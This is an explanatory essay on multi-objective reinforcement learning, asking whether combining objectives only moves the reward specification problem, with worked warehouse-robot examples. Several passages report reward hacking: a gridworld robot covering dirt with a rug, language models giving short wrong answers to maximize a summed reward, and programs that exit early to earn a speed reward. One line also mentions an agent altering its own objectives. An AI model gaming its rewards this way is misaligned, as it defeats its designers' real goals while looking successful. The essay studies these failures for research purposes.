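# Does combining several objectives only move the reward specification problem?

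## What it means to give an agent several objectives

Multi-objective reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which designers score an AI system on several objectives and keep the scores separate. Designers often use it because they cannot define a single score that captures everything they want from the system. Critics argue that this only moves the problem. The system can behave in only one way at a time, so a formula, a rule or a person has to turn the several scores into one choice of behaviour. Whoever designs that step can get it wrong, just as the author of a single score could.

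### Reward and reward misspecification

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, a program that acts in some environment, by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and training strengthens whatever behaviour brings in the most reward over time. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a home robot that learns to put away a mug, gaining reward for moving it closer to the sink and losing reward for breaking it. Training produces a policy, a rule that determines what the agent does in each situation. In the standard set-up, the reward is a single number that "defines the goal of the agent" (*Principles of Robot Autonomy*, 2026), so training takes no account of anything the designers leave out of the reward.

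Reward misspecification is a gap between what designers score an agent on and what they want. Osei (2026) deliberately built a small example in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*. A simulated robot moves around a grid of 25 squares, four of them dirty, and can either carry dirt to a bin or put a rug over it. The reward was based on a simple sensor that counted squares without visible dirt, so a covered square scored as well as a clean one. After 500 practice runs, the robot scored 23 out of 24 on the sensor, having covered two patches of dirt and delivered none to the bin.

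*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) sorts such gaps into three kinds, using the example of a city that wants short commutes and, to cut carbon emissions, gentle acceleration. In misweighting, the reward covers the right things but gets their relative importance wrong, for instance by counting acceleration too little. In ontological misspecification, the reward uses the wrong quantity for the right concept, such as average vehicle speed in place of commute time. In misspecification of scope, the reward measures too narrow an area. A city that monitors only its highways, for example, may push congestion onto local streets. Misweighting is the kind most closely related to the critics' reply, because a designer can list every objective correctly and still weight them badly. Using speed in place of commute time is a fault within one objective, and no way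 of combining that objective with others removes it.

### Value vectors, dominance and the Pareto front

An objective is one thing on which designers score the agent, and most practical tasks have several. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) describes a water reservoir whose operators want electricity, enough water for irrigation and a low risk of flooding. Engineers commonly attach a number to each event (a large penalty for a flood, a reward for power output), add the numbers up, train the agent and watch what it does. If they dislike the result, they change the numbers and train again. *Objective-Behavior Alignment* (Mone, Osika and colleagues, 2026) calls such trial and error nearly universal among expert practitioners. In recent work on training language models, developers reward short responses and correct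 formatting as well as accuracy, and generally just sum the rewards, according to *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from NVIDIA.

The multi-objective approach keeps the numbers apart. Its usual formal model is the multi-objective Markov decision process, which Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, set out in six parts:

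- a set of states *S*, such as the possible positions of a robot and the goods around it;
- a set of actions *A*;
- a transition function *T*, which gives the probability that an action in one state leads to another;
- a probability distribution *μ* over starting states;
- a discount factor *γ*, which sets how much later rewards count compared with earlier ones;
- a reward function **R**.

A multi-objective Markov decision process has the same parts as an ordinary one, but its reward function **R** returns a list of numbers after each action, one for each objective, instead of a single number.

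The value vector of a policy is the list of its expected total scores, again one for each objective. For a policy π it is

**V**(π) = E[ **r**₁ + γ**r**₂ + γ²**r**₃ + … ]

where **r**₁ is the list of rewards after the first action, **r**₂ the list after the second, and E denotes the average over everything that chance may bring. If the task has a fixed end, the total is typically a plain sum without discounting.

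Consider a warehouse robot with two objectives, deliveries made and items broken, both counted per shift. Suppose five policies are available.

| Policy | Deliveries per shift | Breakages per shift | On the Pareto front? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 12 | Yes |
| B | 80 | 4 | Yes |
| C | 50 | 1 | Yes |
| D | 70 | 6 | No: B dominates it |
| E | 60 | 2.8 | Yes |

In the formal model, a higher number is better on every objective, so breakages count as negative and the value vector of A is (100, −12).

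One policy dominates another if it scores at least as well on every objective and strictly better on at least one. B dominates D because the robot makes ten more deliveries and breaks two fewer items under B. A manager who prefers more deliveries and fewer breakages has no reason to run D, however they weigh the two. The Pareto front consists of the policies that no other policy dominates, here A, B, C and E. Switching from any of these to another improves the result on one objective and worsens it on the other.

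A single score ranks any two policies unless they tie, but value vectors often don't. A makes 20 more deliveries than B but causes 8 more breakages, and the two vectors don't show which difference matters more. Dominance therefore gives only a partial ordering, which means that it ranks some pairs of policies but not others. Of the ten pairs among the five policies, it ranks only one, B over D. Roijers and colleagues point out that ranking the rest requires additional information about how to prioritize the objectives.

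### Learning, selection and execution

A designer can combine the objectives at different times. Roijers and colleagues distinguish three stages. In the learning stage, an algorithm produces one or more policies. In the selection stage, a formula or a person chooses one of them, and in the execution stage the agent runs it. A designer who decides in advance to score the robot on "deliveries minus five times breakages" has combined the objectives before learning starts, so a successful algorithm returns one policy, B, and there is nothing left to select. The designer can instead ask the algorithm for a set of policies and combine the objectives at the selection stage.

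Roijers and colleagues illustrate the reasons for waiting with a public transport system that should keep both travel times and pollution low. Suppose the operator pays for pollution with credits whose market price changes constantly. If computing a new plan every day takes too long, planners can compute in advance a set of policies that includes a best one for every possible price, then use the current price to pick from it. Sometimes no price exists. A new train line might make the system more efficient but block a beautiful view, and the designer may be unable to put a number on the view. The users then inspect the set of policies and choose for themselves.

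The size of the set depends on how the warehouse will choose from it. If it will use a weighted sum of the scores, it needs only A, B and C. If it may use any formula that rises whenever one of the scores improves and none worsens, it needs E as well.

### Ways of selecting a policy

A scalarization function turns a value vector into a single number, and the best policy is the one with the highest number. Hayes and colleagues call this a "utility function". The most common choice is the weighted sum, which multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. For the robot, the weighted sum is "deliveries minus *k* times breakages", where the exchange rate *k* is the number of deliveries the designer would give up to avoid one breakage.

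| Policy | Score at *k* = 1 | Score at *k* = 5 | Score at *k* = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 88 | 40 | −140 |
| B | 76 | 60 | 0 |
| C | 49 | 45 | 30 |
| D | 64 | 40 | −50 |
| E | 57.2 | 46 | 4 |

Switching from A to B loses 20 deliveries and avoids 8 breakages, or 2.5 deliveries per breakage avoided. Switching from B to C loses 30 deliveries and avoids 3 breakages, or 10 deliveries per breakage avoided. A therefore has the highest weighted sum when *k* is below 2.5, B when it is between 2.5 and 10, and C when it is above 10. A and B tie with 70 points when *k* is exactly 2.5, and B and C tie with 40 when it is exactly 10. E never comes first, because at every *k* either B or C scores higher.

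Many authors write the weights as positive numbers that add up to 1. In that form, *k* is the weight on breakages divided by the weight on deliveries, and the boundaries fall where breakages carry about 71 and 91 percent of the total weight. Equal weights give *k* = 1 and select A, the policy with the most breakages. This choice isn't neutral, because each weight applies to one unit of an objective, and the designer chose the units. Behaviour can also respond unevenly to changes in the weights. In this example, raising *k* from 2.4 to 2.6 cuts deliveries by a fifth and breakages by two-thirds, while raising it from 2.6 to 9.9 changes nothing. Mone and colleagues warn that in trained systems, too, a small change in the weights can produce drastically different behaviour.

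A nonlinear utility function has no constant exchange rate between objectives. With "deliveries minus the square of breakages", for example, each further breakage lowers the score by more than the one before. B scores highest with 64 points, ahead of E with 52.2 and C with 49, while A falls to −44. It also matters whether the formula is applied to the averages or to each shift before averaging, a choice that makes no difference for a weighted sum. Suppose that under B the robot makes 80 deliveries every shift, breaks nothing on half of its shifts and breaks eight items on the other half. The average is still four breakages, whose square is 16, but the average of the squares is 32, so the score drops from 64 to 48. Hayes and colleagues recommend applying the function to the averages when the user cares about results over many runs, and to single outcomes when only one run matters, as for a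 patient choosing a medical treatment.

A threshold is a level that one objective must reach before the others count. With a cap of five breakages per shift, B, C and E qualify, and B wins on deliveries. With a cap of three, only C and E qualify, and E wins. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) gives a version of the rule that also works when no option can meet the cap. It takes the objectives in order of priority. For each one, it keeps the options that reach the threshold, or the closest ones if none does, and considers only those for the next objective. The paper applies the rule to single actions, but it also works for whole policies. With a cap of half a breakage, it would leave only C. The paper concedes that the threshold value "may be somewhat arbitrary".

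Thresholds already appear in industrial work. In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Tote Allocation*, Sengupta, Liu and colleagues (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania and Amazon, trained a system in simulation to decide which storage containers human and robot stations should empty into others. The main objective is the number of containers emptied per hour, subject to limits on, for example, the share of larger containers on the floor. The team objected to fixing weights in advance because results depend heavily on them and warehouse priorities shift. Instead, people set the limits, and the algorithm adjusts the weights during training to meet them.

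Liu and colleagues describe a training method for language models in which the model receives an easier reward only when a harder one has reached a set threshold. They found that weights alone often failed to protect the harder objective, because the model tended to pursue the easier reward whatever its weight.

Strict priority, also called lexicographic ordering, needs no such level. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, define it as finding the policies that do best on the top objective, then choosing from those the ones that do best on the next, and so on. The robot runs C if avoiding breakages comes first, and A if deliveries do. They see an advantage for safety, since the designer need not know beforehand how much safety is attainable. The drawback is that lower objectives only break ties. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman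 (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, note that the tiniest gain on the top objective outranks a large gain on the next one. If avoiding breakages comes first, a policy with 5 deliveries and 0.99 breakages would displace C, which has 50 deliveries and 1 breakage.

Finally, a person can choose a policy directly from the list. When the list is too long to read, Hayes and colleagues describe software that presents options for the person to compare and models their preferences from the answers. The warehouse has only four policies worth showing. A manager who knows that tomorrow's stock is mostly glass might pick E without naming an exchange rate, a cap or an order of priority.

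## The objection, premise by premise

The objection concerns the step from a set of value vectors to the one policy that the agent runs. In numbered form, the argument is:

1. An agent executes only one policy at a time.
2. When objectives conflict, value vectors alone do not rank the policies on the Pareto front.
3. So something further, such as a formula, a rule or a person's judgement, must select one of them.
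4. That further thing can be wrong, with the same kinds of harm that a badly written single reward causes.
5. Reward misspecification therefore returns at the combination step.

### Why something has to select a policy

If the warehouse runs A on some shifts and C on others, someone still has to set the schedule, which is itself a policy with its own value vector. Alternating evenly between A and C averages 75 deliveries and 6.5 breakages per shift, which is worse than B on both counts. Similarly, if different robots in a fleet run different policies, the warehouse still has to choose the mix.

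The premise about ranking depends on the objectives conflicting. If the robot could learn a policy with 100 deliveries and one breakage, that policy would dominate all the others, and there would be no trade-off to get wrong. In *Alignment by Socialization*, Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) study an agent that must sometimes choose between completing its task and following a rule of conduct. They write that adding objectives "does not by itself resolve the problem", since the agent still has to decide which objective to follow when they conflict.

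Supporters of multi-objective methods also accept that something must select a policy. Roijers and colleagues take what they call a "utility-based approach", which assumes that, before the agent starts work, someone selects a policy by reducing its value vector to a single number. This may happen only in the user's thoughts, they write, "but it nonetheless occurs". They contrast this with an "axiomatic approach", which treats the Pareto front itself as the solution. For the warehouse, that approach produces four policies but doesn't decide which one to run.

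The critics need a weaker premise than Roijers and colleagues assume. A manager who puts breakages strictly first compares the policies one objective at a time, without adding anything up, and still chooses C. A manager who draws lots also selects a policy. The objection applies even if nobody could write the manager's reasoning as a formula.

### How the combination step goes wrong

Suppose the warehouse would give up five deliveries to avoid one breakage, so that B is the right policy. If someone sets the exchange rate *k* to 1 at the selection stage, the robot runs A and breaks twelve items per shift instead of four. Training the robot from the start on the single reward "deliveries minus breakages" would also have produced A.

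The choice of units can cause such a mistake. Equal weights select A if the warehouse counts broken items, but if it records damage in dollars, at $20 an item, equal weights amount to *k* = 20 and select C. Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert argue for the multi-objective approach in *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*, but list this "objective calibration problem" among its unsolved difficulties. They call some relative scale between objectives "unavoidable" and ask how designers can keep one objective from dominating the rest.

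Fixed weights can also fail when circumstances change. In the model that Brennan and colleagues analyse, an agent with a fixed positive weight on its task becomes almost certain to choose the task over the rule of conduct once the task is valuable enough. This happens even in situations where people never reward that choice. Similarly, at *k* = 5 the robot should smash an item whenever doing so gains it six deliveries, which may be acceptable if the item is a mug but not if it is a crate of medicine.

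The damage can be severe in language models. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) trained models on two rewards at once, such as one for a correct answer and one for an answer shorter than 200 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). One small model had to find the remainder when 46 to the power of 925 is divided by 21. After training on correctness alone, it worked out the right answer, 4, in 205 tokens. After training on the sum of the two rewards, it answered "1" in eight tokens. In most runs, the combined reward kept rising while correctness collapsed.

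Their explanation starts from a model that can answer in two ways. The quick way always earns the reward for brevity and earns the reward for correctness with probability η. The careful way earns the reward for brevity with probability η and the reward for correctness with probability η + (1 − η)ρ, where a higher ρ means an easier problem. If each reward is worth one point and the designers add them, the expected totals are

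quick: 1 + η

careful: 2η + (1 − η)ρ

and the quick way leads by (1 − η)(1 − ρ). The lead is positive unless one answer always earns both rewards or careful work never fails. With η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, for example, the quick way scores 1.10 and the careful way 1.01. Now suppose that the designers really care nine times as much about correctness as about brevity, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. By that standard the quick way is worth only 0.19 and the careful way 0.83. Both rewards measure something the designers want, and the error lies entirely in adding them as equals. Li and colleagues define multi-reward hacking accordingly, as a property of the combined reward: the policies that maximize it are worse, by the true standard, than some policy that it ranks lower.

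The experiments are less clean than the calculation. Some models exploited flaws in a single reward, for instance by writing programs that exit at once to earn a reward for speed, and this is partly a fault in the objective. However, Li and colleagues also tried changing only the rule for combining the rewards for correctness and brevity, so that brevity earned nothing unless the answer was correct. One model then solved 58 percent of test problems within four attempts, compared with 22 percent under the plain sum. That is good evidence that the combination step caused much of the harm. Reducing the weight on the secondary reward only delayed the collapse, and a weight that was safe for one model size failed for another.

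### The weak and the strong conclusion

The claim that misspecification returns at the combination step has a weak and a strong version. In the weak version, someone must still choose the trade-off and may choose badly. In the strong version, separating the objectives gains nothing, because designers are as likely to make a mistake as before, and the mistake does as much damage, stays hidden as long and takes as much work to fix.

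The premises support only the weak version of the objection. They establish that an error is possible at the combination step, but not how likely or serious it is compared with an error in a single reward. Critics who say that multiple objectives "merely" move the problem need the strong version, because "merely" rules out any improvement.

Two warehouses could both end up running A when they should run B. In the first, a designer wrote "deliveries minus breakages" before training, and the staff learned about the breakages only after they happened. In the second, a manager picked A from a table that listed twelve breakages per shift, and can switch to B the same afternoon. Someone settled the trade-off badly in both, which is consistent with the weak version. But the manager in the second warehouse had better information and can correct the mistake faster, so the strong version is false there.

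Separating the objectives can also make matters worse. A weighted sum of ten objectives requires nine exchange rates, compared with one for a sum of two. Smith and colleagues point out that the number of ways objectives can combine and balance out grows exponentially, so an agent with many objectives may be no easier to predict. They also worry that an agent whose objectives conflict strongly might have an incentive to alter or remove some of them. Any benefit therefore has to be shown for each method separately.

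People can hold the weak version without the strong one. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) uses the relocation argument against several attempts to specify human values for AI. One proposal is to align AI with principles that a fair process produces. Großmann says this moves the problem from finding the right values to defining a fair process, but still considers the proposal more plausible than assuming that one value system is correct. Großmann also cites Baum and Slavkovik's *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* for the related point that aggregating people's preferences can simply relocate the value judgements.

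### The dispute over scalar reward

A related dispute is whether a scalar reward, a single number, is enough. Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton argued in *Reward is Enough* (2021) that intelligence and its associated abilities can arise from maximizing reward. They held that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, and that methods built for special cases, such as multi-objective learning, do not usually generalize. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley report in *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI* that Sutton responded to a talk of theirs in 2015 by saying that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem".

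Vamplew and his co-authors reply that scalar reward is the special case, since a single reward is a list of length one. They also point out that weighted sums can miss the best compromise, as they would in the warehouse if the manager wanted E.

A nonlinear formula avoids that limit but makes a scalar reward awkward to use. Suppose the robot should make as many deliveries as it can with at most five breakages per shift. Nobody can compute the final score until the shift ends, because a robot within the cap at noon may exceed it by evening. A robot with only this scalar reward would receive a single number at the end of the shift, which makes learning slow. It would also have to track its breakages, since a robot that has broken five items should behave differently from one that has broken none. Vamplew and colleagues argue that an agent that needs this information anyway may as well learn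 from the separate scores directly.

Other papers examine when a scalar reward is adequate in principle. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling et al., 2022) sets out the conditions under which maximizing the expected sum of one reward can capture a goal. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that some environments have tasks that no reward of the standard kind can express. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that a reward function cannot encode incomparable goals, meaning goals that are not equally good even though neither is better.

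These results show limits on what a scalar reward can represent, but they do not refute the objection. A manager who finds lost deliveries and broken heirlooms incomparable must still choose a policy to run. The objection would also remain if Silver and his co-authors were right. A scalar reward can encode an exchange rate of five deliveries per breakage, but the designer has to know that five is the right number.

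On this narrower question, supporters of multi-objective learning accept the weak conclusion. Vamplew and colleagues acknowledge that their method also turns vectors into single numbers, but inside the agent, after the agent has received the separate rewards. They still see three advantages: people find it easier to specify several rewards and a formula for combining them than one complicated reward, the agent can adapt faster when priorities change, and it can explain its trade-offs better. They present the first as an opinion, but they report that in their work on avoiding side effects, single-objective agents took much more time and effort to tune for some problems than multi-objective agents did.

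### Is it just one objective with a longer formula?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, gave the shortest version of the objection in a comment on the article by Smith and colleagues. He asked whether the method isn't just ordinary single-objective learning with the objective *S*(*V*), where *V* is the vector of values and *S* is the scalarization function. He also gave two reasons for keeping objectives separate: people can inspect them and can change how they combine.

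For a fixed weighted sum, the equivalence is exact. Roijers and colleagues show this in one line, where **w** is the list of weights and **r**ₜ the list of rewards at step *t*:

**w** · E[ Σ γᵗ **r**ₜ ] = E[ Σ γᵗ (**w** · **r**ₜ) ]

The left side weights the objectives after adding up the rewards, and the right side weights them at every step. Both give the same total for every policy, so the same policy is best under both.

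The conversion takes more work for other formulas. Suppose the penalty for a shift is the square of the number of breakages, so that four breakages lose 16 points. Deducting one point for each breakage as it happens would take away only 4. A designer can instead deduct 1 point for the first, 3 for the second, 5 for the third and 7 for the fourth, which adds up to 16, but the agent must then keep count of the items it has broken. Roijers and colleagues warn that including such histories can enlarge a problem until it becomes intractable. Vamplew and colleagues add that this kind of conversion works only for formulas that score each outcome separately, not for those that apply to long-run averages.

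Ben Smith accepted most of Byrnes's description in his reply. He mainly had in mind a vector of learned values and a function that combines them, and he considered what to call this a matter of semantics. But he would not call it single-objective learning, because his team's method keeps the objectives separate during learning and combines them when the agent selects an action. If *S* is fixed, this difference in timing may not affect which policy is best. But if *S* turns out to be wrong, the agent still has the separate values it learned.

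Silver and Sutton have since moved towards an adjustable combination themselves. In a 2025 chapter, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, they propose a neural network that selects or combines measurements into one scalar reward according to the user's goal. For a user who wants to get fitter, it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken, and the user's feedback would refine the mixture over time. Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, replies that being able to choose among combinations doesn't help if all of them lead to dangerous behaviour. An agent rewarded for recorded steps might attach the user's tracker to a paint shaker. Giving steps less weight would reduce the reward for doing this but wouldn't fix the faulty measurement.

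### Four tests for a reply

To defeat the strong conclusion, a reply has to show that combining objectives improves on the usual approach, in which a designer writes one score in advance, trains the agent, and changes the score after seeing bad behaviour. A method could improve on this approach in four ways, and it may do well in one but badly in another.

1. Does it reduce what people must specify? Any *k* between 2.5 and 10 leads to B, but a designer who writes the formula before training can't know that, because the boundaries depend on policies the robot has yet to learn. A method that lets people get the right policy from rougher or more familiar information would be an improvement.
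2. Does it make errors cheaper? If the true exchange rate is five deliveries per breakage, running C instead of B costs the warehouse 15 points per shift, and running A costs it 20. A method may reduce the average loss, the largest possible loss or both.
3. Does it make errors easier to see? At *k* = 1, policy A scores 88, and so would a policy with 88 deliveries and no breakages. Someone who sees only the total cannot tell them apart. The question is whether the people responsible would notice a bad trade-off sooner, preferably before the robot starts work.
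4. Does it make errors easier to correct? Once the manager knows that A breaks too much, switching to B may take a new round of training or only a change of setting. It also matters whether the people who notice the problem have the authority to make the change.

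## Does every choice imply weights, a threshold or a utility function?

Choosing a policy from a table implies weights on the objectives if the agent may choose between policies at random and the manager picks from the Pareto front. Outside those conditions, it may not. For example, a manager who picks policy B over policy A gives up 20 deliveries to avoid 8 breakages. A critic could argue that the manager has weighted breakages against deliveries without writing a formula. If every choice implies such weights, picking from a table is just another way of setting them, with the same chance of setting them badly. But even when a choice does imply weights, they differ from weights that a designer has to write down in advance.

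### The supporting hyperplane result

Suppose the robot draws a random number at the start of each shift, runs B with probability *p* and otherwise runs C. On average it makes 80*p* + 50(1 − *p*) deliveries and breaks 4*p* + (1 − *p*) items. In general, mixing two policies with value vectors **V**₁ and **V**₂ gives

*p* · **V**₁ + (1 − *p*) · **V**₂

As *p* rises from 0 to 1, this expression traces the straight line between the two vectors. Any point between two achievable value vectors is therefore achievable, which makes the set convex.

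Now take any policy on the Pareto front of this set and call its value vector **v**. Some weighted sum ranks it first, for the following reasons:

1. The vectors that are better than **v** on every objective also form a convex set. With two objectives it is a quadrant with its corner at **v**.
2. No achievable vector lies in that quadrant, because it would dominate **v**.
3. A straight line can separate two convex sets that do not overlap. (With three objectives it is a plane, and with more a hyperplane.) The line has to pass through **v**, because **v** is achievable and the quadrant begins right next to it.
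4. All points on the line have the same weighted sum, for some list of weights **w**. Every achievable vector lies on the line or on the far side from the quadrant, so none has a higher weighted sum than **v**. No weight can be negative, since part of the quadrant would then fall on the wrong side.

Mathematicians call this line a supporting hyperplane. The one through B and C gives each delivery a weight of 1 and each breakage a weight of −10. With these weights, B and C both score 40, and every other policy in the table scores less.

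Conversely, if all the weights are positive, the policy with the highest weighted sum is on the Pareto front, because any policy that dominated it would have a higher sum. If some weights are zero, a dominated policy can tie for the highest sum. With no weight on breakages, for example, a policy with 100 deliveries and 15 breakages would tie with A. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, prove that when the numbers of states, actions and steps are finite and the agent may randomize, the Pareto-optimal policies are exactly those that maximize some weighted sum with positive weights. In that case the achievable set is a convex polytope, a shape with flat sides and finitely many corners. Li, Ju and Shroff (2024), in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?*, show that in finite problems with discounting, the corners belong to deterministic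 policies, which never choose at random. Their proof assumes that the agent has some chance of starting in every state.

The result concerns expected totals, so it doesn't cover a rule such as "never break more than three items in any one shift". In the proof above, the robot remembers its draw for the whole shift, but Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, shows that this memory is unnecessary in finite discounted problems, because a policy that randomizes afresh in each state can match the expected totals of any other policy. Memory may matter if the objectives come from different models of the environment, such as separate forecasts for a busy and a quiet season. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives a sufficient condition for memoryless policies to reach the whole front in such cases.

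Finally, the result covers only choices on the Pareto front. For example, B dominates an even split between A and C, so no positive weights rank that split first.

### Policies that no weighted sum selects

Many organizations will not let an agent randomize. Szepesvári points out that if a die roll determines what each visitor to a website sees, people will ask who is accountable and how to explain or reproduce the result. The same applies to self-driving cars. But the best deterministic policy can be much worse than the best randomized one. Forbidding randomization also removes the condition on which the supporting hyperplane result depends.

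Suppose the warehouse allows only the five fixed policies. E is then on the Pareto front but, as noted earlier, never has the highest weighted sum. To score at least as well as B, it needs

60 − 2.8*k* ≥ 80 − 4*k*, so *k* must be at least 16.7.

To score at least as well as C, it needs

60 − 2.8*k* ≥ 50 − *k*, so *k* can be at most 5.6.

No number meets both conditions. A manager who runs E on a day when the stock is mostly glass has made a reasonable choice that no weights explain. Roijers and colleagues use the term "convex coverage set" for a set of policies that includes a best policy for every list of weights. For the warehouse, this set consists of A, B and C.

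If the warehouse does allow mixing, E is no longer Pareto optimal, because running B on one third of shifts and C on the rest averages 60 deliveries and only 2 breakages. Mixing can also add options that no deterministic policy offers. *Multi-objective Markov Decision Process* (Feinstein, Kováčová and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that moves left or right once and then incurs one of two kinds of penalty at every step. With a discount factor of 0.9, going left gives a total penalty of 9 units of the first kind, and going right gives 9 of the second. An agent that chooses by tossing a fair coin has an expected penalty of 4.5 of each. That policy is Pareto optimal, and no deterministic policy achieves the same result.

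Other formulas can select E even without mixing. Qiu and colleagues favour one called Tchebycheff scalarization, which measures how far a policy falls short of the best attainable score on each objective and multiplies each shortfall by a weight. It then chooses the policy whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. E makes 40 fewer deliveries than A and breaks 1.8 more items than C. If one breakage counts as 20 deliveries, E's weighted shortfalls are 40 and 36. Its largest is therefore 40, compared with 50 for C, 60 for B and 220 for A, so the method chooses E. Qiu and colleagues prove that this method can reach every Pareto-optimal policy, with or without randomization.

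A critic could therefore drop the claim about weights and make the broader claim that every choice implies some utility function. In one sense this is always true, because anyone can write a formula that gives the chosen policy one point and every other policy none. But such a formula can be written for any choice, however foolish, and it doesn't predict what the manager will do when the options change. Shakerinava and colleagues restate a more substantial claim, von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem that anyone whose preferences among gambles satisfy four axioms (completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity) ranks the gambles by the average value of a single utility function.

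### What a choice reveals about the weights

Even when a weighted sum can explain a choice, the choice may not narrow down the weights much. If the manager was using a weighted sum, picking B shows only that *k* lies between 2.5 and 10. A manager who instead capped breakages at anywhere from 4 to just under 12 would also pick B from the fixed policies.

These explanations lead to different decisions when a new policy becomes available. Suppose engineers train policy F, which makes 90 deliveries and breaks 6 items. Switching from B to F gains 5 deliveries per additional breakage. A manager with *k* = 3 should switch, and one with *k* = 9 should stay with B. A cap of eight breakages leads to F, and a cap of five leads to B. The manager's earlier choice of B therefore doesn't give software enough information to make the next choice on the manager's behalf.

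A mixture can reveal *k* exactly. Suppose a manager who uses a weighted sum chooses to run B on two thirds of shifts and C on one third. Then *k* must be 10, since B alone would be better at any lower value and C alone at any higher one. But a designer who starts from *k* = 10 may not arrive at this mixture, because B, C and every mixture of the two tie at 40 points. Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026) note in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* that a whole face of the achievable set can tie in this way, and that methods based on weighted sums tend to return its corners.

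Qiu and colleagues illustrate the problem with two actions, one scoring 0.2 and 0.8 on two objectives and the other scoring 0.8 and 0.2. With equal weights, both actions and all mixtures of them score 0.5. With any other weights, one of the two pure actions scores highest. A designer who wanted an even mixture therefore could not reliably get it by adjusting the weights, even though it maximizes the equally weighted sum.

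### The price implied by a threshold

A cap of three breakages per shift selects E if the warehouse runs only fixed policies. If the cap applies to the average and the warehouse may mix policies, the best option is to run B on two thirds of shifts and C on one third, which averages 70 deliveries and exactly three breakages per shift. Other caps lead to other mixtures.

| Cap on average breakages | Best mixture | Deliveries per shift | Deliveries gained per extra breakage allowed |
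|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C always | 50 | 10 |
| 2 | B on 1/3 of shifts, C on 2/3 | 60 | 10 |
| 3 | B on 2/3 of shifts, C on 1/3 | 70 | 10 |
| 4 | B always | 80 | 2.5 |
| 8 | A on 1/2 of shifts, B on 1/2 | 90 | 2.5 |
| 12 | A always | 100 | 0 |

No row needs more than two policies. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves a similar result for any formula whose value improves whenever one objective improves and none worsens. The best policy under such a formula is a mixture of deterministic Pareto-optimal policies, with no more policies in the mixture than there are objectives.

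The last column of the table is the price that each cap implies. Mathematicians find it with a Lagrange multiplier, written λ. To find the price at a cap of three, replace the cap with a charge of λ deliveries for each breakage above three and a refund of λ for each breakage below:

score = deliveries + λ × (3 − breakages)

A policy that respects the cap is never penalized, so its score is at least its number of deliveries. The highest score therefore can't fall below 70, whatever λ is. At λ = 5, B scores highest, with 75, but exceeds the cap. At λ = 15, C scores highest, with 80, but has fewer breakages than the cap allows. At λ = 10, B, C and their mixtures tie at 70, the lowest value that the highest score can take. This λ is the Lagrange multiplier, and it equals the ten deliveries that the warehouse would gain by raising the cap from three breakages to four.

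Szepesvári describes such multipliers as conversion factors for merging several rewards into one, but warns that the merged reward is not enough to recover the right policy. With a multiplier of 10, the correct mixture and B alone earn the same merged reward, even though B breaks four items per shift, one more than the cap allows. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) also gives an example in which no linear combination of rewards leads to the desired policy. Its solution is to keep updating the multiplier while the agent works and to include the current value in the agent's observations. In the warehouse, each shift under B would raise the multiplier, and each shift under C, which falls two breakages short of the cap, would lower it twice as far. The robot would run C when the multiplier was above 10 and B when it was below,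 so it would run B about twice as often as C.

Without mixing, a cap may have no such price. Among the fixed policies, raising the cap from 3 to 3.9 gains nothing, and raising it to 4 gains 20 deliveries. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) gives a small mathematical example of the same difficulty. The task is to minimize cos *x*, for an angle *x* between 0 and 90 degrees, while keeping sin *x* at or below a limit of 0.5. The answer is 30 degrees. Suppose a designer drops the limit and instead minimizes cos *x* + *c* · sin *x*, where *c* is a fixed penalty. If *c* is below 1, the minimum is at 90 degrees, where sin *x* is twice the limit. If *c* is above 1, it is at 0 degrees, where cos *x* is largest. If *c* is exactly 1, the two ends tie. No penalty gives 30 degrees, not even the Lagrange multiplier, which here is about 0.58.

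### Why strict priority corresponds to no finite weight

A manager who puts breakages strictly first runs C, and so does one who uses a weighted sum with any *k* above 10. The two rules agree on the five policies in the table but not on every possible list. Under strict priority, a manager would replace C with the earlier policy with 5 deliveries and 0.99 breakages. Under the weighted sum, a manager would do so only if *k* exceeded 4,500, because that policy gives up 45 deliveries to avoid one hundredth of a breakage. If it avoided only one ten-thousandth of a breakage, *k* would have to exceed 450,000. For any finite *k*, a policy could avoid so little breakage that the two rules disagree.

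For a single problem, a large weight on the higher-priority objective is often enough to enforce strict priority. *Complexity of Bilevel Linear and Bilevel Pricing Problems* (2025) describes a well-known method for linear problems in which each objective's weight is *N* times the weight of the next one in priority. This works if *N* is large enough, but in the usual versions of the method the required weights depend on the problem's constraints. *A Non-Archimedean Interior Point Method for Solving Lexicographic Multi-Objective Quadratic Programming Problems* (2021) avoids the search for a large enough number by giving the top objective a weight of 1 and the next an infinitesimal weight. No finite gain on the lower objective can then make up for a finite loss on the higher one.

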